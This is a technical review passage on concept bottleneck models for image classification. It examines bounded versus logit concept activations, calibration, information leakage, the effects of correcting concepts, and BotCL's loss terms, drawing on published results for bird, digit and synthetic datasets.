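| x-rays, all three kinds of training | estimated severity of each finding, in standard deviations from the average | no |
| birds, independent training | probabilities | yes |
| birds, sequential and joint training | logits | no |
| birds, an extra joint model | probabilities | yes |

The citation is most likely there because of the sigmoid function, which turns the birds' logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. This is an interpretation of "boundedness", but it fits how later researchers describe these models. Bogani and colleagues define the concept encoder of a concept bottleneck model as a function whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. *Clarity* (2026) also assumes this range, then names sparsity, precision and accuracy as the criteria for an interpretable model. Researchers now include boundedness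 in their notation but rarely discuss it as a goal.

### Two properties that are easily confused with it

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the term "difference-bounded" for the self-explaining neural network's stability condition. The condition limits how fast the relevances may change compared with the concepts, but it doesn't limit the activations themselves. If the relevances are the same for every input, the network satisfies the condition perfectly, even if one activation is 7 and another is 7,000. Conversely, suppose a network has one concept, whose activation rises from 0.50 to 0.51 between two similar images while its relevance falls from 2 to −2. The activation stays between 0 and 1, but the condition holds for these images only if the constant L is at least 400.

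Sparsity limits how many concepts are active at once. The activations 0, 0, 37 and 0 are sparse, but they could come from a scale with no upper limit. Activations can also fit between 0 and 1 without being sparse, as 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 do. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) includes a typical sparse autoencoder. Its encoder ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and a penalty on the size of the activations keeps most of them small. The penalty discourages large values during training, but a new image can still produce one.

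### Reading a logit and reading a probability

The sigmoid function converts a logit ℓ into

σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

Take the concept "striped chest" and its weight of 2.0 for the Savannah sparrow. The predictor can multiply this weight by the logit or by the probability:

| Logit | Probability | Contribution if the predictor uses logits | Contribution if it uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
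| −2 | 0.12 | −4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 4 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 12 | 1.995 |

With logits, a reader can tell that the third bird's chest contributes three times as much as the second's, but needs to see other birds' logits to know whether 6 is a high value. With probabilities, the reader can see at once that the model has detected stripes in both photographs and that neither contribution could be much larger.

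The bound also makes the weights easier to read. If activations run from 0 to 1, a weight is the most that its concept can add to or subtract from the score. The Savannah sparrow's weights in the earlier example were 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, so its score always lies between −1.5 and 2.5. With logits, the score has no such range. Multiplying all the logits for a concept by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 also leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of a weight means little by itself. A bound does not completely solve this problem, because a bounded activation might only vary between 0.49 and 0.51, and an enormous weight can compensate for that narrow range.

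A probability of 0 means that the concept is absent and contributes nothing to the prediction, whereas a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. An absent concept has a negative logit, so when the predictor uses logits, the missing stripes in the first row of the table count as evidence against the Savannah sparrow.

However, probabilities compress differences near the ends of the scale. Logits of 2 and 6 correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 400 to 1, but their probabilities, 0.88 and 0.998, look similar and have nearly the same effect on the score.

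### The comparison on bird photographs

Koh and colleagues compared the two designs by training two joint models for the birds with the same weight on the concept loss. Their usual model, which gives the predictor logits, had a species error of 0.199. The model that gives the predictor probabilities had an error of 0.224, which is 2.5 percentage points worse but still better than independent and sequential training.

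Koh and colleagues suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. Its slope supports this, falling from 0.25 at a logit of 0 to 0.10 at 2 and 0.0025 at 6. The classification loss adjusts the encoder through this slope, so its influence on a concept is about a hundred times weaker at a logit of 6 than at 0. Another possible reason is leakage, since the logits may have carried more useful information beyond the concepts.

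Correcting concepts worked better in the model with probabilities than in the usual joint model, where corrections did not improve accuracy on the birds. The difference may come partly from how a user enters a correction. With probabilities, the user can mark a concept as present by setting it to 1. No logit is equivalent to this, because the sigmoid function reaches 1 only at infinity, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile as a stand-in.

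This choice can make the correct species less likely when a user confirms a concept that the model predicted correctly. Suppose that the 95th percentile for "striped chest" is 3, and that the model gives a clearly striped Savannah sparrow a logit of 6. A user who confirms the stripes replaces 6 with 3, which lowers the contribution to the Savannah sparrow's score from 12 to 6. With probabilities, the same confirmation changes 0.998 to 1 and raises the contribution slightly, from 1.995 to 2.

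The stand-in also depends on how common the concept is. The rarest attributes that Koh and colleagues kept belong to ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the model gives all of these photographs higher logits than the rest, the 95th percentile falls close to the lowest logit among them. For an attribute that half the birds have, the 95th percentile is the logit of one of the clearest cases. The value used for "present" would therefore correspond to a barely detected concept when the attribute is rare and an unmistakable one when it is common.

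Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object to the procedure on theoretical grounds in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. When a concept is present, its logits are spread over a range of values, and by Bayes' rule their distribution depends on how common each logit value is overall. The procedure ignores this dependence because it replaces the distribution with one number derived from the sigmoid. Their alternative adds a penalty that draws each activation towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent, and a user corrects a concept by entering one of these numbers. These activations have no upper or lower limit, so a model does not need to be bounded to have a known value for "present", which is what makes the correction simple.

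Another design, ProbCBM, represents each concept with a list of numbers and learns one list for "present" and one for "absent". According to *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the two lists are nearly identical for a concept the model cannot recognise, so correcting that concept hardly changes the prediction.

Using probabilities also does not guarantee that corrections help. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the comparison with SkinCon, a set of skin images in which medical experts had labelled the concepts. Correcting concepts increased the average error of the sequential model and of both joint models, including the one that used probabilities. They suspect that the available concepts were too limited to determine the diagnosis.

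### When 0.8 does not mean 80%

A concept activation is calibrated if its values match how often the concept is present. If a model gives "striped chest" an activation of 0.8 in 1,000 photographs of birds, about 800 of the birds should have striped chests. The sigmoid function keeps the activation between 0 and 1 but doesn't guarantee that it is calibrated.

The way Koh and colleagues train on the birds gives a reason to expect otherwise. Absent labels outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so a model could do well by mostly predicting "absent". To prevent this, they weight each concept's loss by this imbalance. If a present label counts nine times as much as an absent one, the activation that minimises the loss is

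c = 9p / (9p + 1 − p)

where p is the true chance that the concept is present. For a chance of 10%, the activation is 0.5. An activation of 0.8 corresponds to a chance of only 31%. A designer who knows the weight can reverse this formula, but a user who sees only the 0.8 will be misled.

Mutually exclusive properties cause another problem. Concept bottleneck models usually treat wing colour as several yes-or-no concepts, such as "black wing" and "red wing", and nothing makes their probabilities add up to 1. Almudévar and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data in four classes of unequal size. The separate yes-or-no scores were poorly calibrated and often close to 1 for more than one class at once. These errors may not show up in accuracy, which depends only on which class scores highest.

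Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a model can be well calibrated on its final prediction, such as the species, while its concept scores are unreliable. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, measured the calibration of the concepts by sorting the predictions and adding up the differences between scores and outcomes. Three designs that rely on vision-language models, LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, were seldom well calibrated. LF-CBM, for example, was well calibrated on a dermatology dataset but on none of the others. The design proposed in *Concepts Worth Having* was the best calibrated on every dataset except Shapes3D, where it came second.

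Even a well-calibrated 0.5 can have more than one cause, and a user who sees only that number cannot tell which. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train several concept detectors, average their probabilities, and use entropy to separate the causes. If two detectors both give 0.5 for a photograph, each is uncertain. If one gives 0.01 and the other 0.99, the average is also 0.5, but both are confident and one must be wrong. The entropy of the average is 1 bit in both cases. In the first, all of it comes from uncertainty within the detectors, while in the second, 0.92 bits come from their disagreement.

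Scores can be useful without being calibrated, as long as values near 0.5 mark the less certain concepts. On the bird data, Shin and colleagues halved the species error by correcting the 12 concepts with scores closest to 0.5, whereas correcting concepts in random order took 43 corrections. Sorting logits by their distance from 0 gives the same order, so the bound was not essential.

The scale from 0 to 1 also has no value for "cannot tell". When a part of the bird was not visible, Koh and colleagues set its concepts to 0 during corrections. A black tern whose wings were out of sight would thus be treated as a bird without dark wings. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. As they replaced more of the predicted values, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level.

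### Other ways to bound a concept

A designer can bound an activation without the sigmoid function. The resulting numbers may look alike, but they mean different things:

| Method | Range | What 0.8 means |
|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0 to 1 | an 80% chance that the concept is present, if calibrated |
| cosine similarity | −1 to 1 | the image's representation is at an angle of 37° to the concept vector |
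| softmax over concepts | 0 to 1, adding up to 1 | this concept gets 80% of the total and the others share 20% |
| exp(−d), as in ProtoTree | 0 to 1 | the nearest patch is at a distance of 0.22 from the prototype |
| rounding | 0 or 1 | the model passes on 1, as it would for 0.51 |

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the representation. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they get the same score for every concept, even if the greater length reflects a more distinct stripe. The ends of the scale can also be misleading. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a similarity of 0.3 may be unusually high. A reader who takes 1 as the standard would think it low. (ProtoPNet's similarity score has an upper limit too, but one that depends on the small constant ε and that few readers would guess.)

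With a softmax over concepts, a concept's activation can change even when its own score stays the same. If "striped chest", "white throat" and "warm-coloured eyebrow" have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the striped chest an activation of 0.79. If the throat's score rises to 2, the striped chest falls to 0.47, although the stripes are as clear as before. A softmax therefore suits alternatives, such as wing colours, better than properties that a bird can have together. PIP-Net applies a softmax to each patch, where competition between concepts makes more sense because a small patch often shows only one thing. Another option is k-means, which groups similar representations and can describe an image by how strongly it belongs to each group. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* uses these soft assignments as concept values.

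Rounding turns soft concepts, which the model passes on as probabilities, into hard ones. Hard concepts are the simplest to read and prevent some leakage, but they treat a bird with a barely detected stripe like one with an obvious stripe. Shin and colleagues found that models using hard concepts started with higher errors. The gap narrowed quickly once the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts, which are the most likely to fall on the wrong side of 0.5.

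### Whether people read bounded scores better

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) rank 0-or-1 concepts as the most understandable, probabilities as somewhat understandable and unbounded values as the least understandable. They argue that people can reason more easily about whether a bed is present than about a 0.74 probability that it is. They also suggest that AI developers may be comfortable with probabilities while lay users prefer binary values. The ranking is plausible, but it is an assumption of their method, not a result.

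What they did measure is how closely each kind of explanation reproduces the output of an ordinary network that classifies scenes. Each explanation used 16 concepts, and lower distances mean a closer match:

| Task of the network | Distance with unbounded concepts | Distance with binary concepts |
|---|---|---|
| indoor or outdoor | 0.93 | 4.20 |
| 16 broad types of scene | 1.26 | 2.95 |
| specific scenes, such as "bedroom" | 2.20 | 4.12 |

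Ramaswamy and colleagues see this as a trade-off for understandability. However, the comparison overstates the effect of rounding, because the binary explanations used human labels instead of rounded predictions. Part of the difference may come from cases where the network's features and the labels disagree.

No published study seems to have tested whether people understand the same concepts better with bounded or unbounded scores. The closest studies tested other things. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), the same four researchers divided 125 people into four groups. Three groups used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and the fourth used example images, so the study tested the number of concepts and not their scale. Bogani and colleagues showed all concepts as coloured boxes, blue for detected and grey for not detected, so their participants never saw a graded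 score. In the Blackjack study by Furby and colleagues, participants used continuous sliders to change concepts that can only be true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth 10. Bogani and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have known what a value in the middle meant.

The best indirect evidence comes from *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), which asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. In a training phase, participants saw the app's answers, in some groups with explanations, and then judged new cases without help. They understood explanations about categorical features, such as whether the drinker's stomach was full or empty, more readily than explanations about continuous ones, such as weight or units of alcohol. This favours binary concepts over graded ones, but a full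 stomach and a weight of 80 kg differ in more than their scale, and the study did not present the same feature both ways. It also gives little guidance on choosing between a probability and a logit, since both are continuous.

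## What a bounded activation can still hide

Suppose a concept-based model for 200 bird species has a concept called "has wings", whose activation always lies between 0.501 and 0.700. Every bird has wings, and any activation above 0.5 counts as "present", so the model gets this concept right in every photograph. But it also gives each species its own activation value. For example, Savannah sparrows get 0.627 and Le Conte's sparrows get 0.628. The predictor can then identify the species from "has wings" alone.

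A linear predictor can do this if it can add a constant to each score. Let c be the activation and t the number assigned to a species, and let the species' score be t × c − t²/2. The species whose number is closest to c then always has the highest score. Its lead over the next species is only 0.0000005, but multiplying all the weights and constants by ten million raises the lead to 5, and softmax then gives the right species a probability of about 99%.

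Limiting an activation to the range from 0 to 1 does not limit how finely it can vary. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can take more than eight million values between 0.5 and 1. Training is unlikely to produce a code that relies on such small differences, but activations can carry hidden information about the species without one. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, or an average of about 0.07 bits from each of the 112 concepts that researchers usually use for CUB.

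### Correct concepts and a false explanation

The wings example is an extreme case of leakage, where an activation contains information beyond what the concept means and the prediction uses it. The model's explanation would list "has wings" with an activation of 0.627 and a very large weight. These are the numbers the predictor used, but a reader would falsely conclude that the model recognised the sparrow because it has wings. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each activation falls.

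*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describe. Training can therefore lead the model to encode signs of spread in the activation for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change this hidden information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

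### Predicting odd and even digits from "is 4" and "is 5"

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur even when the concept encoder never learns from the final task. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained an encoder with sigmoid outputs on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Both labels were "no" for every image, so they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two activations distinguished odd from even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

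Another experiment used three independent numbers, x, y and z, for each example, and seven input features computed from them. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to decide whether at least two were. A model was then trained jointly with concepts for x and y only. It reached an AUC of 0.999 on the task, although the best possible AUC with the true labels for these two concepts is 0.875, because the answer depends on z whenever x and y have different signs.

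The activations for the other two concepts contained hidden information about z. Each predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but also predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. Because the three numbers were independent, the AUC for the sign of z would have been 0.5 if each activation had contained information only about its own concept.

Adding a third, unlabelled activation to hold the missing concept did not solve the problem. The activations for x and y still predicted the sign of z with an AUC of nearly 0.7. The spare activation's AUC for z averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since the activation then tracks the concept in reverse, so the spare activation probably captured z in some runs but not in others. In the whitening test on digits, decorrelating the activations was not enough either.

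### How the extra information gets in

Mahinpei and colleagues explain leakage in terms of the decision surface, the boundary where a classifier gives a concept a probability of 0.5. The further an input is from this surface, the closer its activation is to 0 or 1. An activation therefore indicates both which side of the surface the input is on and how far away it is. A faintly striped chest might get 0.7 and a boldly striped one 0.99. If species differ in how bold their stripes are, the predictor can use that difference, even though the label only records whether stripes are present. Several concepts together can locate an input quite precisely, much as distances from several landmarks locate a point on a map.

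In the experiment with odd and even digits, the encoder had no examples of 4s or 5s from which to learn a meaningful boundary, but its outputs still varied with the image. The activations for "is 4" and "is 5" correlated at −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone distinguished odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also compared bounded and unbounded activations on artificial data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts:

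| What the predictor receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| true concept labels | 74.5% |
| predicted concepts, sigmoid activations | 89.5% |
| predicted concepts, unbounded activations | 95.9% |
| the two input features themselves | 99.3% |

The sigmoid function removed less than a third of the advantage that unbounded activations had over the true labels. In principle, it could have left the whole advantage intact. Apart from rounding at the extremes, it destroys no information, because the formula ln(c / (1 − c)) turns a probability c back into the original logit. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the way the function squeezes the inputs together, which makes the task harder to learn.

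### Two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much an activation reveals with how much the true label reveals. In their formulas, ĉᵢ is the activation of concept i, cᵢ is its true label and y is the class. H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

The concepts-task leakage score measures extra information about the class:

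CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

The interconcept leakage score measures how much more two activations reveal about each other than their labels do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and the whole model's scores are their averages over the concepts or pairs of concepts. The activation for "has wings" would get 1, the worst possible concepts-task score, because it fully reveals the species even though the label provides no information about it. In the experiment with x, y and z, the true label for x provides 0.19 of the 1 bit needed for the task. An activation that revealed the signs of both x and z would provide 0.5 bits, so its score would be the difference, 0.31.

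The subtraction can also hide leakage. If an encoder recognises a concept poorly, its activation loses some of the concept label's information about the class. Leaked information can offset this loss and bring the score to 0. A model can also score near 0 because its prediction does not depend on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports a concepts-task score of 0.052 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based design, and explains that the second model predicts the class label from the image rather than from its concepts.

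Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against what they call intervention performance. They trained a predictor on the true concept labels and measured its accuracy. They then replaced all the concepts in the model under test with the correct values and subtracted its accuracy from the predictor's. The difference, called the intervention loss here, is large if the model depended on something other than the correct values.

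Across eight datasets and variants, concepts-task leakage had a correlation with intervention loss of 0.49 to 0.84, with 0.72 on CUB. The older oracle impurity score had a correlation of only 0.44 on CUB and was above zero even for models that round their concepts. Almudévar and colleagues, however, found that the older score closely followed how much information about unlabelled properties remained in the activations, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90.

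### What a bound reduces

Parisini and colleagues selected three pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but different amounts of leakage. All the models trained jointly, and λ is the weight on the concept loss:

| Data | Activations | λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial table | sigmoid | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| artificial table | logits | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
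| dSprites | logits | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | sigmoid | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Shapes3D | sigmoid | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The first pair supports using a bound. The two models look equally good, but correcting every concept reduces the logit model's accuracy to about 70%. Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because the result of correcting a logit also depends on which numbers stand for "present" and "absent".

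However, the last model in the table is bounded and lost the most accuracy. It had predicted every concept and every class correctly, so correcting its concepts only moved the activations to exactly 0 or 1. Accuracy still fell from 100% to about 33%, which means the predictor had relied on the activations' exact values.

These pairs are illustrations, since the researchers picked them for their differences in leakage, but the broader comparison supports the same conclusion. With little concept supervision, bounded and unbounded (logit) models leaked about equally. More supervision reduced leakage in both, but less effectively in the logit models, whose lowest achievable leakage was higher on every dataset.

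Neither kind of model reached zero leakage. When λ was about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the task properly, and in others leakage rose again. The wings example suggests why supervision alone is not enough. A model could fit its 200 codes between 0.99800 and 0.99999. The concept loss would then be at most 0.002 per photograph, while guessing among 200 species gives a classification loss of 5.3. Encoding the species would therefore reduce the total loss even if λ were 10.

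A bound therefore makes leaked information harder to use, and strong concept supervision increases the penalty for encoding it. But any activation that can vary continuously can still carry leaked information.

### Rounding to 0 or 1

Hard concepts have no intermediate values in which to hide extra information, since the predictor receives only 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues write that models with hard concepts have no leakage by definition, and both of their leakage scores for these models were close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even meaningless binary concepts can carry a surprising amount of information.

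They used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, with the task of recognising the even ones. For each concept, they divided the space of possible images in two with a randomly chosen flat boundary and labelled each image by the side it fell on. These concepts correspond to nothing a person could name. The researchers then predicted the task from the binary labels, and separately from the activations of a network trained on those labels:

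| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with binary labels | Accuracy with soft activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Parisini and colleagues count only information that the true labels lack. Information in the random binary labels is in the true labels by construction, so it would not affect their scores. Mahinpei and colleagues are concerned with information the designers did not intend the concepts to convey.

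The difference matters because binary concepts can carry a lot of information. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own. A model with eight well-chosen but meaningless concepts could identify every species with zero leakage, as Parisini and colleagues define it, but nobody would understand its explanations. Zero leakage guarantees that the predictor uses only the labels, not that the labels mean anything to people.

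How the predictor is trained also matters. In the hard models of Parisini and colleagues, it learns from the true concept labels, so it cannot learn to exploit the encoder's mistakes. If it learns from the encoder's rounded predictions instead, it can use those mistakes as information. For example, an encoder might wrongly mark "white throat" as present for only one species, and the predictor could learn to recognise the species by this error.

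In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested hard models that do train jointly. Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer described the images, and then retrained each model. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from leakage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hard model got 1% right, the same as guessing. The label-free model LF-CBM, which passes on unbounded continuous activations, got 65% right, about as many as with the proper labels. Its accuracy apparently didn't depend on what its 892 concepts were named.

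This test is a little easy for hard models. When labels are random, the best guess for a concept is the same for every image, so little variation is left after rounding. The test also included no model with ordinary sigmoid activations, so it doesn't show how much of the difference a bound alone would make.

### When the displayed number is not the one the model uses

In a concept embedding model, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, each concept has a bounded activation, but the predictor receives something else. The encoder produces two lists of numbers for every concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". From these it computes a probability p that the concept is present, and then mixes the lists:

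v = p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

The user sees p, but the predictor receives v, and the bound on p does not limit what the predictor uses. In the models that Parisini and colleagues trained, each concept's list has 16 numbers, so the 112 bird concepts give the predictor 1,792 numbers. The lists differ from image to image, and they can contain any other information about the image because the concept loss only requires that p be correct.

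The design is more accurate than an ordinary concept bottleneck model when the concepts are incomplete. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to leakage. Across their models, task accuracy rose with how much information the lists contained about the class, but did not follow concept accuracy. They also cite earlier results on CUB, where removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed accuracy.

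Stronger concept supervision made each list better at predicting its own concept, but also the other concepts. Some of the improvement on other concepts may be legitimate where the concepts are correlated, because the measure for lists does not subtract how well one concept's true labels predict another's.

Parisini and colleagues identify another problem, which they call alignment leakage. Training often includes random corrections, which give the model the true value of a concept and make it use the corresponding list. The model can learn to put more information about the class in the list for the correct value than in the other list. For a bird with a striped chest, the "present" list might identify the species while the "absent" list contains almost nothing useful. Correcting the concept to "present" would then improve the prediction by switching to the more informative list, even if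 the predictor did not use the stripes. They found this effect on CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on the other three datasets they tested.

### The cost of removing leakage

Almudévar and colleagues remove leakage by adding a loss term that penalises information each concept's activation has about the image beyond what the label reveals. In practice, this term pulls the activation towards 3 or −3, as described earlier. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise would drown out a code hidden in the third decimal place, whereas a bound or a concept loss would not.

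They tested the method on Shapes3D with an intentionally inadequate set of concepts. The task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts covered only its colour and size. On CUB, they used 12 of the 27 groups of attributes. The two rounding methods in this table also model how concepts depend on one another:

| Model | Shape named correctly, Shapes3D | Species named correctly, CUB |
|---|---|---|
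| concept bottleneck model with logits | 100% | 77.6% |
| autoregressive model, rounded concepts | 29.7% | 75.5% |
| stochastic model, rounded concepts | 29.7% | 73.5% |
| new loss term, low weight | 100% | 78.3% |
| new loss term, medium weight | 32.2% | 77.4% |
| new loss term, high weight | 30.1% | 73.5% |

There are four shapes, so 30% is not much better than guessing. The ordinary model classified every shape correctly from activations that were supposed to represent colour and size, and it also predicted all the concepts correctly. Its accuracy on the task depended almost entirely on leakage. On CUB, where the concepts are more informative, removing the extra information reduced accuracy by at most about four percentage points.

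The low-weight model also shows how a leakage measure can miss the information that matters. Almudévar and colleagues measured how much the activations revealed about the colours of the floor and walls. The low weight reduced this from 18.1% of the possible amount to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, so it must have kept information about the shape.

Hard concepts do not have to reduce accuracy much. Park found that rounding soft concepts to hard ones lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on CUB and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own design uses hard concepts and was more accurate than the soft model on both datasets, with 72.4% against 67.5% on CUB. It estimates the probability that an image belongs to each of several unlabelled groups, each with a typical combination of concepts. One group, for instance, consists mostly of uniformly black birds from several species. The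 model predicts concepts more accurately because the groups capture which ones usually occur together.

However, the model averages its predictions over possible combinations of zeros and ones, weighted by their probabilities. Park's ordinary hard model does the same. The model's certainty about a concept can therefore still affect the result, which would not happen if the model rounded each activation once.

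The remaining option is to improve the concepts. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several predictors on the true labels. If even flexible predictors perform poorly, the concepts are incomplete, and the model will either be inaccurate or be likely to leak. In their experiments, removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. If only the linear predictor performs poorly, the task depends on combinations of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express. Training can then distort the activations to compensate, so a linear predictor can make the concepts less trustworthy even though its weights are easy to read. Leakage was higher in seven of nine such comparisons.

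Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the gap between soft and hard concepts as a warning. In their example, a shop wants to predict which fruit will sell. The concepts "apple" and "grapefruit" are useless because about half of each kind sells. If soft activations still predict sales well, an expert can investigate what they encode and might find that customers prefer small apples and acidic grapefruit. Replacing the original concepts with "small apple" and "acidic grapefruit" makes the hidden information explicit.

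### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because complete sets of concepts are rare. It calls leakage benign if the activations preserve all the information about the class that is missing from the concept labels, and if the useful information about each concept is confined to the part of the model that a correction changes.

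To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures classification errors when every concept is set to its true value. The main test used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model trained with this loss, with 500 unlabelled activations besides the 22 concepts, identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained concept bottleneck model with the same concepts. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

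The two models also seemed to use the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five activations with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two training runs of the ordinary model shared 4.5, while the large model without the new loss shared only 2.0 with the ordinary one. This is good evidence that the new loss keeps the concepts important. But the comparison covers only the five largest weights, and 500 smaller ones could together influence a prediction more.

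Espinosa Zarlenga points out that any model with an incomplete set of concepts gives partial explanations, whether or not it leaks. If a model uses only the 22 concepts, its explanation omits facts about the bird, but if it also uses 500 unlabelled activations, the explanation omits part of what determined the prediction. A user who only wants the most accurate answer may accept the second omission, but a doctor who needs to check the reasoning may not.

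*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that leakage can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions and still make corrections harmful. As an invented example, suppose that an encoder sometimes mistakes twigs for stripes, and that an unlabelled activation is on when it does. The predictor can learn to reverse the value of "striped chest" whenever this activation is on. If a user corrects the concept but the activation stays on, the predictor will reverse the correct value and make a mistake.

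Verghese and colleagues then trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, the models did slightly better on average once all the concepts were correct. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. An additional penalty for corrections that increase the loss reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The increases were generally small, with the largest in each model averaging 0.0054 without the additional penalty and 0.0004 with it.

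## What changes when the criteria are combined or people correct the concepts

Tying concepts to examples, separating them and bounding their activations address different weaknesses, so some designers do all three in one model. If the model does well, researchers can run an ablation to help explain why, removing or weakening one part and keeping the rest unchanged. Other designers let people correct the concepts after training, or use a second AI model to label them beforehand.

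### A loss term for every criterion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, describe BotCL, which learns a chosen number of concepts without concept labels. For each concept, the network computes a map of where the concept appears in the image. It adds up the map and applies the tanh function, which gives an activation between 0 and 1. A linear classifier receives only these activations. For photographs, the loss is

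classification loss + 0.1 × contrastive loss + 0.01 × consistency loss + 0.05 × distinctiveness loss + 0.1 × quantisation loss

Three of these terms roughly match the three criteria:

| Loss term | What it rewards | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | image regions that activate the same concept have similar features | similarity to examples |
| distinctiveness | the average features of different concepts differ | disentanglement |
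| quantisation | activations are close to 0 or 1 | boundedness |
| contrastive | images of the same class have similar activations, and images of different classes do not | none |

The tanh function already bounds the activations, and the quantisation loss penalises values in the middle. For an activation t, the loss is (|2t − 1| − 1)², which is 1 when t is 0.5, 0.04 when t is 0.9, and 0 when t is 0 or 1.

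With 50 concepts, BotCL identified 74.0% of the birds in CUB, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same type and 64.2% for a self-explaining neural network. In the ablations, the contrastive loss contributed most to accuracy, even though it doesn't correspond to any of the criteria. The consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on photographs, and training failed when their weights were large.

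Strengthening the quantisation loss reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain that BotCL's activations store extra information, such as how large an area the concept covers, which is lost when the activations have to be near 0 or 1. This extra information is a form of leakage, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from making the explanations more faithful.

The researchers measured the quality of the concepts on artificial images of 15 shapes, five of which determined the class. BotCL was 99.8% accurate with 15 concepts, but its concepts often covered more than one shape, and their purity was 0.74 out of 1. The clustering method k-means reached a purity of 0.98 but an accuracy of 74.7%. Grouping by similarity produced purer concepts than training for the task, even when that training included the extra loss terms.

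Wang and colleagues also tested the concepts with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 20 participants for each digit concept and 30 for each bird concept. Participants looked at images with the concept's location highlighted and chose phrases that described it, or "none of them". For comparison, they did the same with regions that the researchers had marked by hand and with random scribbles:

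| Source of the regions | Found a consistent meaning, digits | Found a consistent meaning, birds | Pairs of answers that matched, digits | Pairs of answers that matched, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marked by hand | 100% | 95% | 84% | 60% |
| BotCL | 83% | 87% | 58% | 53% |
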